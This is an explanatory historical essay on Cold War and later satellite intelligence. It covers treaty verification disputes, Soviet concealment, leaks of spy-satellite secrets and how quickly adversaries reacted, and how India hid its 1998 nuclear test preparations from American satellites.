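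Complaining about a suspected violation also revealed what the watcher could detect. From 1973, American receivers picked up a signal during Soviet missile tests like that of the SA-5 air defence system's radar. The ABM Treaty forbade testing such a radar against ballistic missiles. The United States complained in February 1975 and detected no more of the activity after that month. Moscow maintained that the radar had only been taking measurements for the test range, which the treaty allowed. The Pentagon paper leaves open whether this was true or the Soviets had been trying to turn the SA-5 into a missile defence. The end of the activity could not settle the question, and the Soviets had learned from the complaint that the Americans could recognise that signal at that range.

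The senators recommended that outside experts devise ways to cheat on SALT II, using roughly as much knowledge of American collection as the Soviets probably had. Analysts could then work out which signs of cheating to look for.

### Encrypted telemetry

SALT II allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile, and treated a missile as new if its size or weight differed from an existing type's by more than five per cent. American analysts could use satellite pictures to help estimate length and diameter, but relied heavily on telemetry to estimate weight.

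The method rests on Newton's second law. Suppose an engine pushes with constant thrust and burns r kilograms of propellant a second. As the missile gets lighter its acceleration rises. If an on-board instrument reads a₁ at one moment and a₂ after t seconds, then, ignoring air resistance, the mass at the first moment was

m₁ = r × t × a₂ / (a₂ − a₁).

If a missile burns 100 kilograms of propellant a second and its acceleration rises from 20 to 50 metres per second squared over a minute, its mass falls from 10,000 to 4,000 kilograms. A radar tracking the flight can estimate the two accelerations, which show that the missile lost 60 per cent of its mass, but not whether it started at 10,000 kilograms or 20,000. To work that out, an analyst needs the burn rate, which the missile's designers can encrypt in its telemetry.

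As a compromise, the negotiators agreed that each side could encrypt telemetry except where doing so impeded verification of the treaty. This left the testing side to judge which channels the other side needed. The Soviets reportedly asked in the Commission which channels the Americans needed, and the Americans refused to say because the answer would have revealed what their receivers could collect.

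The two sides never resolved the dispute under SALT II. The US Senate did not ratify the treaty, though the Reagan administration observed it informally as an "interim restraint", according to Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating*. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Soviet noncompliance* lists encryption as an unresolved issue, along with concealment of the link between a missile and its launcher. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the SALT limits. Early in 1987, in the White House's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, he complained that the Soviets had still not corrected their violations, despite talks in the Commission and his own meetings with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

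### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In the summer of 1983, an American satellite photographed a large new radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's periphery, facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could also guide a missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometres inside the border and faced north-east across Siberia.

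The Soviets could not hide a structure of that size, so they said it would track objects in space, which the treaty permitted. American analysts objected that it closely resembled known Soviet early-warning radars, such as the one at Pechora. As in Cuba, a standard design made a new site easier to recognise.

Some American critics wanted to respond by leaving the treaty. Hamm's *Soviet SALT Cheating*, a 1983 paper for the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, urged withdrawal unless Moscow could show that its radar and weapons programmes were not meant for missile defence. The administration stayed in the treaty and kept raising the matter. In 1987 the Soviets let American congressmen walk through the unfinished buildings. Two years later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty, and the government agreed to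 dismantle it.

This was the clearest outcome of the four disputes, but it took six years and a change of Soviet leadership. The photographs immediately showed the radar's location and orientation, but they were not enough to get an admission.

### Reagan's directive on Soviet concealment

On 12 October 1983, a few months after the discovery at Krasnoyarsk, Reagan signed a secret directive, *Soviet Camouflage, Concealment and Deception* (NSDD 108). In it he declared that several recent discoveries revealed "previously unsuspected success" by the Soviet maskirovka programme. Many of these discoveries emerged only after analysts went back over years of accumulated intelligence. He added that a Soviet directorate for strategic maskirovka issued orders to many parts of the government, and that Soviet planners prepared a concealment plan for each weapons system as they developed it. If so, the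 Soviet Union had by then adopted much of what Sozinov had asked for in 1966.

Reagan ordered the intelligence agencies to counter foreign concealment and deception by setting up a central unit of at least ten people and a full-time team at each agency that collected intelligence. He wanted a progress report by 1 December and a full report by 1 February 1984. The full report had to cover leaks about American collection systems. In one such leak, a former CIA employee sold the KH-11 satellite's manual to the Soviets in 1978.

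The directive's claim of success is hard to judge. The declassified text gives no examples, and according to FAS the government released most but not all of the directive in 2011. The leadership bunkers at Chekhov and Sharapovo fit the description, since an Air Force team had recently identified them from ten years of imagery. The directive was also a highly classified internal order, so Reagan was not using it to persuade the public. But the agencies that supplied the evidence stood to gain staff from the directive, and by 1983 the administration already had a very negative view of Soviet compliance.

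### From START to the end of New START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which Washington and Moscow signed in 1991, settled the telemetry dispute by replacing the contested exception with a general ban on encryption and jamming. With limited exceptions, each side had to broadcast its flight-test telemetry openly, then hand over recordings and the information needed to interpret them. Analysts no longer had to reveal which channels they could receive, because they were entitled to all of them.

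START also let each side ask the other, up to seven times a year, to display its road-mobile launchers in the open at a chosen base, with the shelter roofs drawn back, so that satellites could count them. The negotiators exempted environmental shelters from the ban on concealment, accepting the principle that the Americans had defended over the Minuteman silos. They could agree to this because inspectors now visited the bases.

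START expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011 and kept START's promises not to interfere with national technical means or use concealment that impeded them. It had no limit on the weight a missile could carry, so the negotiators needed less telemetry and agreed to exchange data on up to five launches a year. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States stopped sending telemetry that June. The treaty's only permitted extension ran out in February 2026, with no successor in place.

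The ABM Treaty had already ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew. After February 2026 neither Washington nor Moscow had a bilateral treaty duty to leave its strategic missiles visible to the other's satellites. Two older treaties on underground nuclear explosions, in force since 1990, still give some protection to satellite monitoring. They renew automatically unless one side gives notice. The one on peaceful explosions provides for verification by national technical means, and both forbid interference with those means. Neither treaty bans concealment or covers missiles, submarines or radars.

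## Leaked satellite secrets and how fast adversaries reacted, 1977 to 2026

The Soviet Union warned its troops before a satellite passed overhead, but this worked only if Soviet trackers knew which satellites carried cameras. In the 1960s the trackers saw through the American cover story for Discoverer. In December 1976 the United States launched a photographic satellite that they did not identify as one, and for more than a year Soviet troops left equipment in the open beneath it.

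That satellite was the first KH-11. Older American photographic satellites recorded images on film and dropped it by parachute for aircraft to catch. The KH-11 had a digital camera behind a mirror about 2.4 metres wide, and it sent its pictures to the ground through relay satellites. Covault (2016), in *The Inside Story of How Aviation Week's Decision to Sit on One*, describes how he worked out most of this by early 1977, as a reporter for *Aviation Week* magazine, from the size of the rocket, the orbit, and tips from engineers and military officers. The orbit was about 240 kilometres higher than that of the film satellites then in use.

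Covault asked the Pentagon whether publishing the story would do harm. General David Jones, acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed the story and asked him to hold it, which the magazine did. Jones told him that intercepted messages showed the Soviets had mistaken the KH-11 for an advanced weather satellite. They were not closing missile silo doors or covering new aircraft when it passed, and the United States was seeing details of the warheads on Soviet intercontinental missiles for the first time.

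Covault was recalling a conversation from almost forty years earlier. But Wilson (1978), in *Soviets Learned of Spy Satellite From U.S. Manual*, had already reported in The Washington Post that the Soviets misclassified the KH-11 as non-photographic, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA, 2019) gives the same account. All three accounts rest on the word of American officials, and none reproduces the intercepts or explains the mistake. Soviet trackers probably expected a photographic satellite to fly low and drop film, but the KH-11 flew higher and dropped none.

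### The sale of the manual

William Kampiles worked at the CIA from March to November 1977 as a watch officer, summarising reports from around the world. A copy of the KH-11 satellite's top-secret technical manual was kept in a file near his desk. According to *United States v. Kampiles* (1979), the federal court opinion rejecting his appeal, he handed the table of contents and first section to Michael Zavali, a Soviet military attaché and intelligence officer, in Athens on 23 February 1978. He delivered the other seven sections on 2 March, and Zavali paid him $3,000.

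In May Kampiles told a former CIA colleague that he had met a Soviet agent and fooled the man into thinking he still worked for the agency. His lawyer later claimed that Kampiles had hoped this would persuade the CIA to send him back to Athens as an undercover agent. The CIA instead flew him to Washington, where its officers and the FBI interviewed him on 14 August. He confessed the next day, and after a trial in November a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison.

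According to DIA, the Soviets greatly increased their efforts to avoid detection during 1978, and the KH-11 satellite recorded fewer troop deployments, SS-20 mobile missiles and Backfire bombers. The Soviets were hiding even types of weapons that American satellites had already photographed. DIA's photo interpreters warned counterintelligence officers that someone had probably told Moscow what the satellite could do.

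### How long the Soviets took to react

The Soviets had gone 14 months without understanding the satellite. Their countermeasure lag, the time between learning how they were observed and changing their behaviour, starts on 2 March 1978, when Zavali had the whole manual.

Nobody has published the date on which the pictures fell off, but the other dates limit it. DIA reports that the change in Soviet behaviour led the CIA to look for a leak, and the Seventh Circuit mentions an investigation into the KH-11 breach already under way when Kampiles sat down for his interview on 14 August. If both are right, the Soviets had reacted by then:

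lag ≤ 2 March to 14 August = 165 days, or about five and a half months.

Even if DIA has the order of events wrong, Wilson reported on 23 November that the Soviets were moving weapons out of the KH-11's view, so they reacted within 266 days of the sale. Both figures probably overstate the Soviets' reaction time, because they include the time the Americans needed to notice the gap in their pictures.

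The Soviets could react this quickly because they already had a warning system and only had to add one satellite to it. In August 1978, Admiral Dan Murphy of the National Security Council tried to stop *Aviation Week* from finally publishing its story, arguing that the manual might not have circulated widely in the Soviet military. The warning system weakens this argument, because missile crews only needed to know when to take cover and did not have to read the manual. Covault replied to Murphy that the Justice Department had already announced the manual's loss, and the magazine ran a short article on 28 August that did not mention digital imaging.

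Wilson's officials could not be sure that the manual was the only reason for the hiding. The best evidence that it was the main reason is that the Soviets reportedly moved weapons when the KH-11 was due over particular places. If they had tightened concealment generally, every photographic satellite would have photographed less, while a drop confined to the KH-11 would indicate that they had learned about that satellite. DIA mentions a drop only for the KH-11 but gives no figures for it or for any other satellite. Kampiles may also not have been the only source. The headline of the Press' *Secret satellite manuals missing* (1978), a newspaper report from the time of his trial, indicates that the CIA had lost more than one copy.

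The damage was uneven because crews could drive an SS-20 into a shed or fly a Backfire to another base, but they could not move a missile silo or a submarine under construction. Administration officials therefore argued that the United States could still check compliance with arms control treaties, while intelligence professionals called the loss a "disaster". Both views were reasonable because the treaties limited launchers, which satellites could still count, but the warhead details that Jones had described to Covault were visible only through open silo doors, which crews could close.

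### Judging what an adversary knows

The National Reconnaissance Office's *Cover, Deception, and Perception Related to NRO Launches* (1995) describes how the agency, which runs American spy satellites, tried to find out which of its secrets rival states had learned. The paper is a declassified working draft, with many passages missing and others in note form, but it sets out a method.

The first step is to look for countermeasures. If troops cover equipment when a satellite passes, their commanders evidently suspect that it carries a camera. The draft recommends asking how extensive a rival's warning programme is and looking for responses such as false fire damage and false craters on runways. A crater painted on a runway suggests that the enemy expects to be photographed from above.

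The second step is to collect what the rival could have read, including press coverage of launches, books about satellites, and the documents that known spies such as Kampiles sold. Analysts then judge which of these the rival believes, since the rival must check the same mixture of true and false reports for consistency. The draft assumes that published accounts of a satellite programme become more accurate as it ages, because more people know about it and outsiders can connect more of the visible evidence.

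A state that leaves its missiles uncovered may not know about the satellite, may not care, or may want the satellite to see them, so its behavior can mislead analysts about what it knows. According to the draft, the more accurately a rival understands American sensors, the better it can feed them false data. In the KH-11 case, the Americans had evidence from intercepted conversations as well as from equipment left uncovered, and the two agreed.

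The draft also explains why a satellite's purpose had become harder to hide. In the early 1960s the Air Force adopted a policy called Raincoat, which withheld publicity for all its space projects so that the secret ones would not stand out. By 1995 officials were no longer willing to impose the burden of that secrecy on ordinary programmes. The draft concludes that passive concealment would become less effective as rivals learned more, and the agency should consider more active measures.

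### Boyce, Lee and the telemetry satellites

Christopher Boyce was a clerk at TRW, a California company that built satellites for the CIA. From April 1975 to December 1976, he and a childhood friend, Andrew Daulton Lee, sold documents to Soviet agents in Mexico City and Vienna. *Soviet Spies Got Data on Satellites Intended for Monitoring Arms Pact* (Lindsey, 1979) revealed that the documents covered Rhyolite and Argus, two satellite systems that intercepted the telemetry of Soviet missile tests. The government had kept this out of their trials, where prosecutors discussed only a satellite that the CIA never built.

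The first Rhyolite reached orbit in June 1970, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Eavesdroppers in Disguise*, and the Soviets reportedly did not know its purpose until they bought the documents. That gave the Americans almost five years of undisturbed collection. The Soviets began encoding their telemetry about six months after the two men's arrest, so around mid-1977.

The lag is much less certain than for the KH-11. The encoding came more than two years after the first sale but little more than six months after the last, and nobody has published a list of which documents changed hands when. Lindsey calls the link between the sale and the encoding uncertain. The Soviets also had other reasons to suspect that someone was listening. *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016) recounts that by the 1970s the National Security Agency had a network of ground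 stations to collect telemetry, and the armed forces used ships and aircraft, which are hard to hide. Encoding protected missile tests against all of these as well as against Rhyolite.

### Pictures that reached the public

A leaked photograph reveals less than a manual, but still allows a rival to estimate the camera's performance. Resolution worsens in proportion to distance, so if an analyst finds a detail of size r in a picture taken from distance R, then from a shorter distance h the camera should resolve details of size

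r × h / R.

Suppose the picture was taken from 811 kilometres away and shows details as small as 23 centimetres, about the best that a 2.4-metre mirror could do at that distance. From 300 kilometres the same camera should resolve 23 × 300 / 811, or about 8.5 centimetres. Printing and copying blur a picture, so the camera may resolve finer detail than this estimate.

In 1984 Samuel Loring Morison, an analyst at a US Navy intelligence centre, cut the secrecy markings off three KH-11 satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction and sent them to *Jane's Defence Weekly*, a British magazine. The magazine put one on the cover of its 11 August issue, according to The Space Review. Richard Hineman, a CIA deputy director, testified at Morison's espionage trial that the satellite had taken the pictures from as far away as 504 miles (811 kilometres), according to *Satellite Unchanged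 From Manual Bought by Soviets, U.S. Officials Say* (Lardner, 1985).

Hineman called the publication "potentially" damaging. He conceded that the pictures could tell the Soviets nothing about the satellite's capabilities that they had not already learned from the manual Kampiles sold. But the manual dated from 1976, before the satellite was in use, and described what its designers hoped it would do. Hineman argued that the Soviets could not be sure the satellite worked as planned until they had evidence such as the photographs. The argument makes sense, but similar photographs had already been published. *Aviation Week* had printed a KH-11 picture of a Soviet airfield in 1981, and Iranian students had published others that American troops left behind in the failed hostage rescue of 1980.

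Jeffrey Richelson, an academic who testified for the defence, said the Soviets had learned nothing important from the pictures, as Lardner reported in *3 Secret Photos Called Nothing New to Soviets* (1985). Richelson had once compiled a three-volume study of public information about reconnaissance satellites, and the government had classified it top secret. Hineman gave no example of the Soviets hiding anything because of the *Jane's* photographs. The carrier was too large to move, so they could hardly have hidden it.

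China's response to American satellites cannot be traced to a single leak. Aftergood (2008), in *China Takes Steps Against Imagery Reconnaissance*, published a July 2007 analysis by the US government's Open Source Center, based on Chinese news reports and military publications. It found that China knew some key specifications of American imaging satellites and was training its forces in camouflage and deception against both military and commercial satellites. The analysts thought much of this knowledge could have come from watching American military operations, or from authorised and unauthorised disclosures in the American press, but they could not say how much came from each. The contribution of leaks is therefore unknown, and there is no starting date from which to calculate how quickly China reacted.

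President Trump gave rivals newer information on 30 August 2019, when he posted a picture of a damaged Iranian launch pad. He had seen it in his intelligence briefing about an hour earlier, according to Yahoo News' *More than two years after Trump tweeted a classified image of Iran* (2021). Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on satellite imagery, estimated its resolution to be three times better than that of the best commercial pictures. *Trump tweeted an image from a spy satellite, declassified document shows* (Brumfiel, 2022) quotes Robert Cardillo, a former head of the agency that analyses such images, who assumed that Russia and Iran had studied the picture closely because the United States would have set up a task force to study a Russian one.

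Former officials disagreed about how much harm the picture's release had done. One from the National Reconnaissance Office put the damage at "billions" of dollars and said the agency had become less confident that its satellites would still detect what they had before. A former senior intelligence official remembered "no particular angst". They also disagreed about how secret the picture had been. By December 2021 Iran had taken steps to make its launches harder to analyse from space, but Lewis found the cause "hard to disentangle", because the Iranians had learned from the picture and also knew that he and other outside analysts were publishing studies of their launch sites from commercial images.

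### The dispute over harm

Officials who want leakers punished argue that each disclosure teaches adversaries what to hide. James Bruce, the former CIA officer who wrote about the Soviet leadership bunkers, argued for prosecution in a 2003 article, "The Consequences of Permissive Neglect". AlterNet's *Escalating Secrecy Wars* (2003), a hostile account, quotes him as saying that the government should stop leaks even if it had to send "SWAT teams into journalists' homes".

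The KH-11 case best supports this argument, since the Soviets hid weapons within months of buying the satellite's manual. But a spy sold it to them, and the press had kept the same secret for a year and a half at the Pentagon's request. Early reports also overstated the loss. In August 1978 intelligence sources spoke of "irreparable harm", according to *'Irreparable Harm' Seen in Sale of CIA Data to Russ*, but at Morison's trial seven years later the prosecution acknowledged that the satellite still worked as the manual described. American officials were still using it to watch Soviet shipyards and give early warning of military activity.

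Sceptics also point out that governments disclose secrets themselves. FAS's *Some Unauthorized Disclosures of Classified Info Are Routine* notes that security agencies often share classified information with reporters as part of their normal work. Jones did so in 1977, when he rewarded Covault for his silence with a series of top-secret briefings on the Soviet space programme. One briefing was the source for *Aviation Week*'s March 1978 report that the Soviets were building a space shuttle. Diplomats can reveal methods too, as American officials did in 1995 when they confronted India with evidence that it was preparing a nuclear test.

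Outsiders have trouble judging the harm from leaks, mainly because the evidence is usually classified. The public hears that a source of intelligence was lost, but cannot check when that happened or what else changed around then. Osama bin Laden's satellite phone is the best-known example. The 9/11 Commission wrote that al-Qaeda's leaders stopped using a means of communication "almost immediately" after a leak to The Washington Times, which had mentioned the phone on 21 August 1998. President George W. Bush repeated the story in 2005. The Washington Times (2005) replied that Time magazine, CBS and CNN had reported on the phone first.

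The Washington Examiner's *Sarah Sanders cites 'urban myth' about bin Laden phone to criticize media* adds that Taliban officials told Time about the phone in 1996. It also cites a study of court records by two former prosecutors, who found that bin Laden stopped using the phone on 9 October 1998. That is 49 days after the article, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that he stopped "almost immediately". Glenn Kessler, a Washington Post reporter, called the story "groupthink" on a WNYC Studios programme. A co-author of the book that popularised the story replied on the same programme that he had two or three sources, and that a former White House counter-terrorism official remembered events the same way.

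CIA officials instead blamed a Washington Post story of 17 August 1998 for making bin Laden give up the phone, according to a writer they spoke to (Washington Times, 2018). The Post had quoted a former CIA counter-terrorism official, so its story may have revealed more than the phone's existence, which bin Laden's enemies already knew about. But the United States also fired cruise missiles at his camps on 20 August, three days after the Post's story and a day before the Washington Times article of 21 August. Surviving that attack gave him good reason to stop transmitting, whatever he had read. The intercepts might show whether he grew more cautious before or after the strike, but the government has not released them.

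## India's nuclear tests, seen coming in 1995 and missed in 1998

In December 1995 American diplomats told India that they knew it was preparing a nuclear test, and showed an Indian official a satellite photograph of the site. India did not test then, but in May 1998 it exploded five nuclear devices at the same site, and the United States had no warning. The 1995 protest had given India some idea of what American analysts looked for, but that explains only part of the surprise, because American intelligence had also missed India's first test in 1974.

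### The first surprise, 1972 to 1974

Around the beginning of 1972, secret sources told American intelligence that India was about to test a nuclear device. The State Department's intelligence bureau assessed the reports on 14 January, in a document included in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). The bureau's analysts thought India could easily test at an underground site that would be hard to discover, such as an abandoned mine. They wrote that an Indian effort to hide the preparations "may well succeed" because Washington had given intelligence on the subject a "relatively modest priority".

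In June a Japanese diplomat, Ryohei Murata, told the State Department that India had decided to test a device in the Thar Desert, in Rajasthan. Officials discounted this because it was not his ministry's official view. In August a formal American estimate put the chance that India would decide to test at "roughly even". According to the historian George Perkovich, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved the final preparations a month later. In 1973 John Pinajian, an American scientist posted to India, suspected a coming test because Indian officials kept him away from key people and laboratories. The American embassy nevertheless judged in January 1974 that an early test had become less likely, partly because India's economy was in trouble. On 18 May India exploded a device near Pokhran, in the Thar Desert.

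The intelligence agencies' own review, finished that July, found "no sense of urgency" about India. Reporting on the subject had declined from October 1972, just after Gandhi gave her approval. Analysts had assumed that somebody else was looking for hard evidence of India's intentions. They had asked for satellite photographs, but nobody asked the photo interpreters to examine them. Censors removed the passage about what the satellites had covered, so it is unclear whether the pictures showed the test site. The reviewers recommended giving nuclear proliferation a much higher priority, but a follow-up study in 1976 found that their advice had had little effect.

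### What the satellites saw in 1995

India did not test again for 24 years, though it came close several times. According to Fair's *Learning to Think the Unthinkable* (2005), Gandhi approved another test in 1982 or 1983 and withdrew her approval within a day. According to the Bharat Rakshak Monitor (2001), an Indian military enthusiasts' journal, she authorised two shafts in 1982, one more than 200 metres deep and the other more than 150, and Prime Minister Narasimha Rao authorised a third in 1995. If that account is right, India had done most of the deep digging, which is hard to hide, years before it used the shafts.

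In November 1995 American satellites detected work at Pokhran. Burr (2013) published e-mails from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that describe what analysts saw. They were watching a mound of earth for filling a test shaft once the device was in place, and cables of the kind that run down the shaft to carry measurements from the explosion. On 13 December they noted that one thick cable had become two thinner ones joined together. Two days later the cables looked different again, perhaps only because the satellite had photographed them from another angle. "Lotsa trucks and folks" were busy at a drill site, near a vehicle with a satellite dish. The writers called the evidence "clear as mud". It showed that people were working at a test site, but not that India had decided to test.

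On 10 December the State Department sent its ambassador, Frank Wisner, instructions for a protest. Within a few days he met A. N. Varma, Rao's principal secretary, showed him a satellite photograph of the site and warned that a test would "backfire". President Clinton telephoned Rao, who said that India would act "responsibly". American officials wanted to keep the matter private, but on 15 December The New York Times reported their suspicions. Some Indians thought the story was a planted leak, but Burr writes that the reporter, Tim Weiner, had followed up a tip from an expert outside government.

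The protest may not have been what stopped the test. A State Department analyst wrote in January 1996 that it would be "vintage Rao" to let the scientists prepare without authorising them to go ahead, and Burr concludes that Rao did this. It is therefore uncertain what Washington gained by showing the photograph.

The Indians could learn a good deal from Wisner's evidence. The engineers at Pokhran knew which trucks had stood where on which day, so they could have worked out from even an undated picture roughly when the satellite had taken it and how much detail the satellite could record. Clark (2021) writes in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* that the evidence showed the movement of vehicles and test equipment, and that it gave India an "excellent understanding" of the signs American analysts used. The State Department withheld more than 20 documents from the file that Burr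 published, and the released ones do not record which signs Wisner pointed out.

### Keeping the decision secret

Atal Bihari Vajpayee, leader of the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), authorised a test during his 13 days as prime minister in May 1996. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India is now a nuclear weapons state* (2001), engineers had already put the devices in the shafts when he called off the test because his government was about to fall. That August, when he was in opposition, he asked Wisner, "What if we start underground tests?" The embassy reported that he favoured a test.

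Vajpayee returned to power in March 1998 on a manifesto that promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". On 20 March he told the heads of the nuclear and missile programmes to be ready, and on 9 April he told them to fix a date for the tests. They needed 30 days to prepare. India's president, who did not know of the plan, would be in Latin America until 10 May. Rajagopala Chidambaram, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, had a daughter getting married on 27 April, and his absence from the wedding would have attracted attention. The planners settled on 11 May.

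Very few people knew in advance about the 1998 tests. Even the defence minister, George Fernandes, did not know, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. Indian officials assured the Americans that India would first review its whole security policy and set up a National Security Council. AP reported that a State Department spokesman counted 20 high-level contacts in which Indians had said there were no immediate plans to test, and called this "a campaign of duplicity". Some of these officials may have believed what they said. The American review of the failure to foresee the tests, led by the retired admiral David Jeremiah, found evidence that not all of India's leaders knew about them, according to a transcript released by the CIA (1998).

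### Hiding the work at Pokhran

American officials have confirmed the concealment at the site only in general terms. The CIA (1998) acknowledged on 12 May that the Indians "went to some lengths to conceal their activities and intentions". Jeremiah said they had avoided giving any signs that they might have learned were useful to American intelligence. The details come from press reports in the weeks after the tests and from later Indian accounts, including a book by the journalist Raj Chengappa that the Nuclear Weapon Archive used. The Indians who supplied them were proud of having fooled the CIA and may have exaggerated.

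According to these accounts, the army engineers did much of their work at night and at dawn returned the heavy equipment to where it had stood the day before. An analyst who compared pictures from two successive mornings would see a bulldozer in the same place and might conclude that it had not moved.

The engineers shaped heaps of sand to look like the nearby wind-formed dunes. They buried the cables and replanted native vegetation on top. The American e-mails of December 1995 support this part of the account, since they show analysts worrying about cables and mounds of earth. The e-mails became public only in 2013, so the Indians who described the hidden cables years earlier could not have taken the detail from them.

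The engineers also put camouflage netting over the shafts, and a photograph on the Nuclear Weapon Archive's site shows it at one shaft mouth. The site's author points out that if this shaft dated from the early 1980s, it had presumably stood uncovered for almost two decades, so adding netting might have given it away. The Irish Times' *250-strong scientific team toiled secretly on project for four years* quotes official sources as saying that the test equipment had been moved underground after Western newspapers exposed the preparations in 1995.

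Scientists travelled to Pokhran in small groups under false names. Clark says they pretended to be going to conferences or seminars elsewhere, and that at the site they wore army fatigues so that satellite images would show only soldiers maintaining a range. To protect radio and telephone traffic, the Indians gave the shafts code names such as "White House" and "Taj Mahal". Clark relies on press reports for this, and no declassified American document yet confirms the uniforms or the code names.

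The claim that India timed the tests to coincide with sandstorms is the most doubtful part of the story. CIA Director George Tenet told lawmakers that India had deliberately chosen a season of frequent sandstorms, which would blind the cameras and wipe out tyre tracks. Indian newspapers said the same, adding that infrared sensors struggle in the desert's daytime heat. But the planners' timetable is enough to explain the date, because they chose the first convenient day after the scientists' 30 days were up. Sandstorms may still have helped them, though dust would not have stopped the two American radar satellites.

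The evidence that India used a missile test as a distraction is also weak. India has a missile range at Chandipur, on the east coast, more than 1,600 kilometres from Pokhran. According to Clark, the Indians prepared to test a small anti-aircraft missile there, the Trishul, and brought in extra equipment to make it look like a test of the much larger Agni. American satellites reportedly then concentrated on Chandipur. When a reporter asked Jeremiah about this, he replied, "I wouldn't give too much credence to that report." Unlike the newspapers Clark cites, Jeremiah had seen the American records.

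### Gaps between the satellites

The Indians could calculate when satellites would pass, as U. R. Rao of India's Space Commission told a magazine that month (The Week's *POKHRAN2@20* (1998)). A week after the first tests, Thomson (1998), in *India evaded sypsats?*, used public orbital data to work out when five American satellites, three KH-11s and two Lacrosse radar satellites, had been above Pokhran's horizon. He found gaps of three to nearly eight hours, usually two a day.

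His table lists 13 passes for 10 May, clustered so that two of the gaps between them lasted more than five and a half hours each. A crew that lost an hour and a half to covers at each pass would have had two working periods of more than four hours. If the passes had been evenly spaced, the crew would have had only about 20 minutes to work at a time.

The Indians could not do all the work between satellite passes on the night of 10 May. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, they sealed the first shaft at 8.30 p.m., the second at 4 a.m. and the third at 7.30 a.m. Thomson's table lists eight passes between about 7 p.m. and 4.10 a.m. local time, three of them by radar satellites. The sheds over the shafts must have hidden much of the work.

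The Indian team planned to fire at 9 a.m. By Thomson's figures, no satellite was in range from shortly after 4 a.m. until 9.38. The team fired almost seven hours late, at 3.43 p.m., in the middle of the next long gap. The Nuclear Weapon Archive does not explain the delay. Long gaps made up about ten hours of that day, so both times could have fallen in them by chance.

Thomson wondered whether secret satellites missing from his table filled the gaps in coverage. But coverage may also have been thinner than the table suggests. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) describes American scrutiny of Pokhran as regular but not constant.

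### The last hours

The day after the first tests, officials were still telling reporters that there had been nothing to see, which soon turned out to be wrong. *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise* (1998) quotes one as saying of the satellites, "Our overhead saw and heard nothing."

CBS News' *How Did CIA Miss Nuclear Blasts?*, citing The Washington Post, reported that a satellite had picked up "clear-cut evidence" of test preparations at midnight on Sunday, Washington time, six hours before the explosions. Recent activity at the site had looked routine, so none of the analysts tracking India's nuclear programme were on duty. They saw the pictures when they came to work on Monday, after the explosions.

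Thomson's table supports the timing. A KH-11 came into range of Pokhran at 12:08 a.m. Washington time, mid-morning in India, and stayed in range for 18 minutes. The engineers had sealed the last shaft about two hours earlier. If they had fired on schedule, the satellite would have arrived half an hour too late to give warning.

Rediff's *Why the CIA failed to detect plans for Pokhran* (1998) gives a different account, based on a later Post report. A satellite recorded bulldozers near the site on 8 May, three days before the tests. Shortly after 3 a.m. on 11 May, an analyst saw a photograph of fences being removed, and experienced officers took nearly five more hours to arrive and review it. The Nuclear Weapon Archive also describes an analyst who had spotted suspicious activity and was waiting for a second opinion.

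The accounts disagree about whether anyone looked at the pictures before the explosions, and Jeremiah did not settle the question. Asked whether only one analyst had been on duty, he said he did not know, but that one was regularly assigned to the task. The accounts agree that no warning reached policymakers in time. Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, skipped an article about India while reading The New York Times that Monday morning. India "could hardly have been further from my mind", he wrote in his memoir, whose first chapter Brookings (2016) published.

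### Why the Americans missed it

Tenet appointed Jeremiah on 12 May and asked for his findings within ten days. The full report stayed secret, but Jeremiah described its main conclusions at a press conference on 2 June. Asked how far the surprise was an American failure and how far an Indian success, he said, "About equal." Jeremiah was not an outside critic, since Tenet had commissioned the review and accepted all its recommendations, but his criticism was still severe. Tenet admitted in *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet* (1998) that the agencies "did not get it right".

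Indian skill and the history of the site both made the analysts' job harder. Jeremiah said that much of the activity of 1995 and 1996 had also gone on in the early 1990s and continued until the tests, so analysts had to distinguish the last few days before the tests from years of similar work. India's nuclear programme was also home-grown, which Jeremiah thought made some of its features hard to observe. The interpreters who identified the missile sites in Cuba knew the standard Soviet layout, but analysts had no such pattern for an Indian test.

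The agencies also had few human sources who could have explained the pictures. Rediff reported that the CIA had failed to recruit any spies with information on India's nuclear intentions, and that India had recently expelled the agency's deputy station chief after he tried to recruit the head of Indian counter-intelligence. Another Rediff story reported that Sandy Berger, the president's national security adviser, said Washington knew more about North Korea's nuclear programme than about India's.

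Yet the concealment was incomplete, since satellites photographed the bulldozers and the fences. Low priority explains why nobody acted on these pictures. After the tests, Jeremiah put ten analysts and three assistants on the existing evidence for about five days, and they pieced together signs that something might be happening. They knew the answer, and they had 50 analyst-days to spend on a question that one person had normally covered. Jeremiah said that the agencies collected far more than they could read, and left "an awful lot of stuff on the cutting room floor". The 1974 reviewers had also complained of unexamined photographs. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, calls the official explanations of the two failures "strikingly similar".

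An official quoted in The Independent blamed "complacency". Jeremiah thought this unfair, because the agencies had been reporting on India's programme throughout. He put more weight on the belief, shared by intelligence officers and policymakers, that BJP leaders would drop their campaign promises once in office, as Western politicians do, and would not risk economic sanctions. On 13 April, four days after Vajpayee told the scientists to fix a date, a CIA paper suggested that no change in India's nuclear policy was imminent. Academics made the same mistake. Best quotes one who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the new government was unlikely to antagonise the United States "by going openly nuclear".

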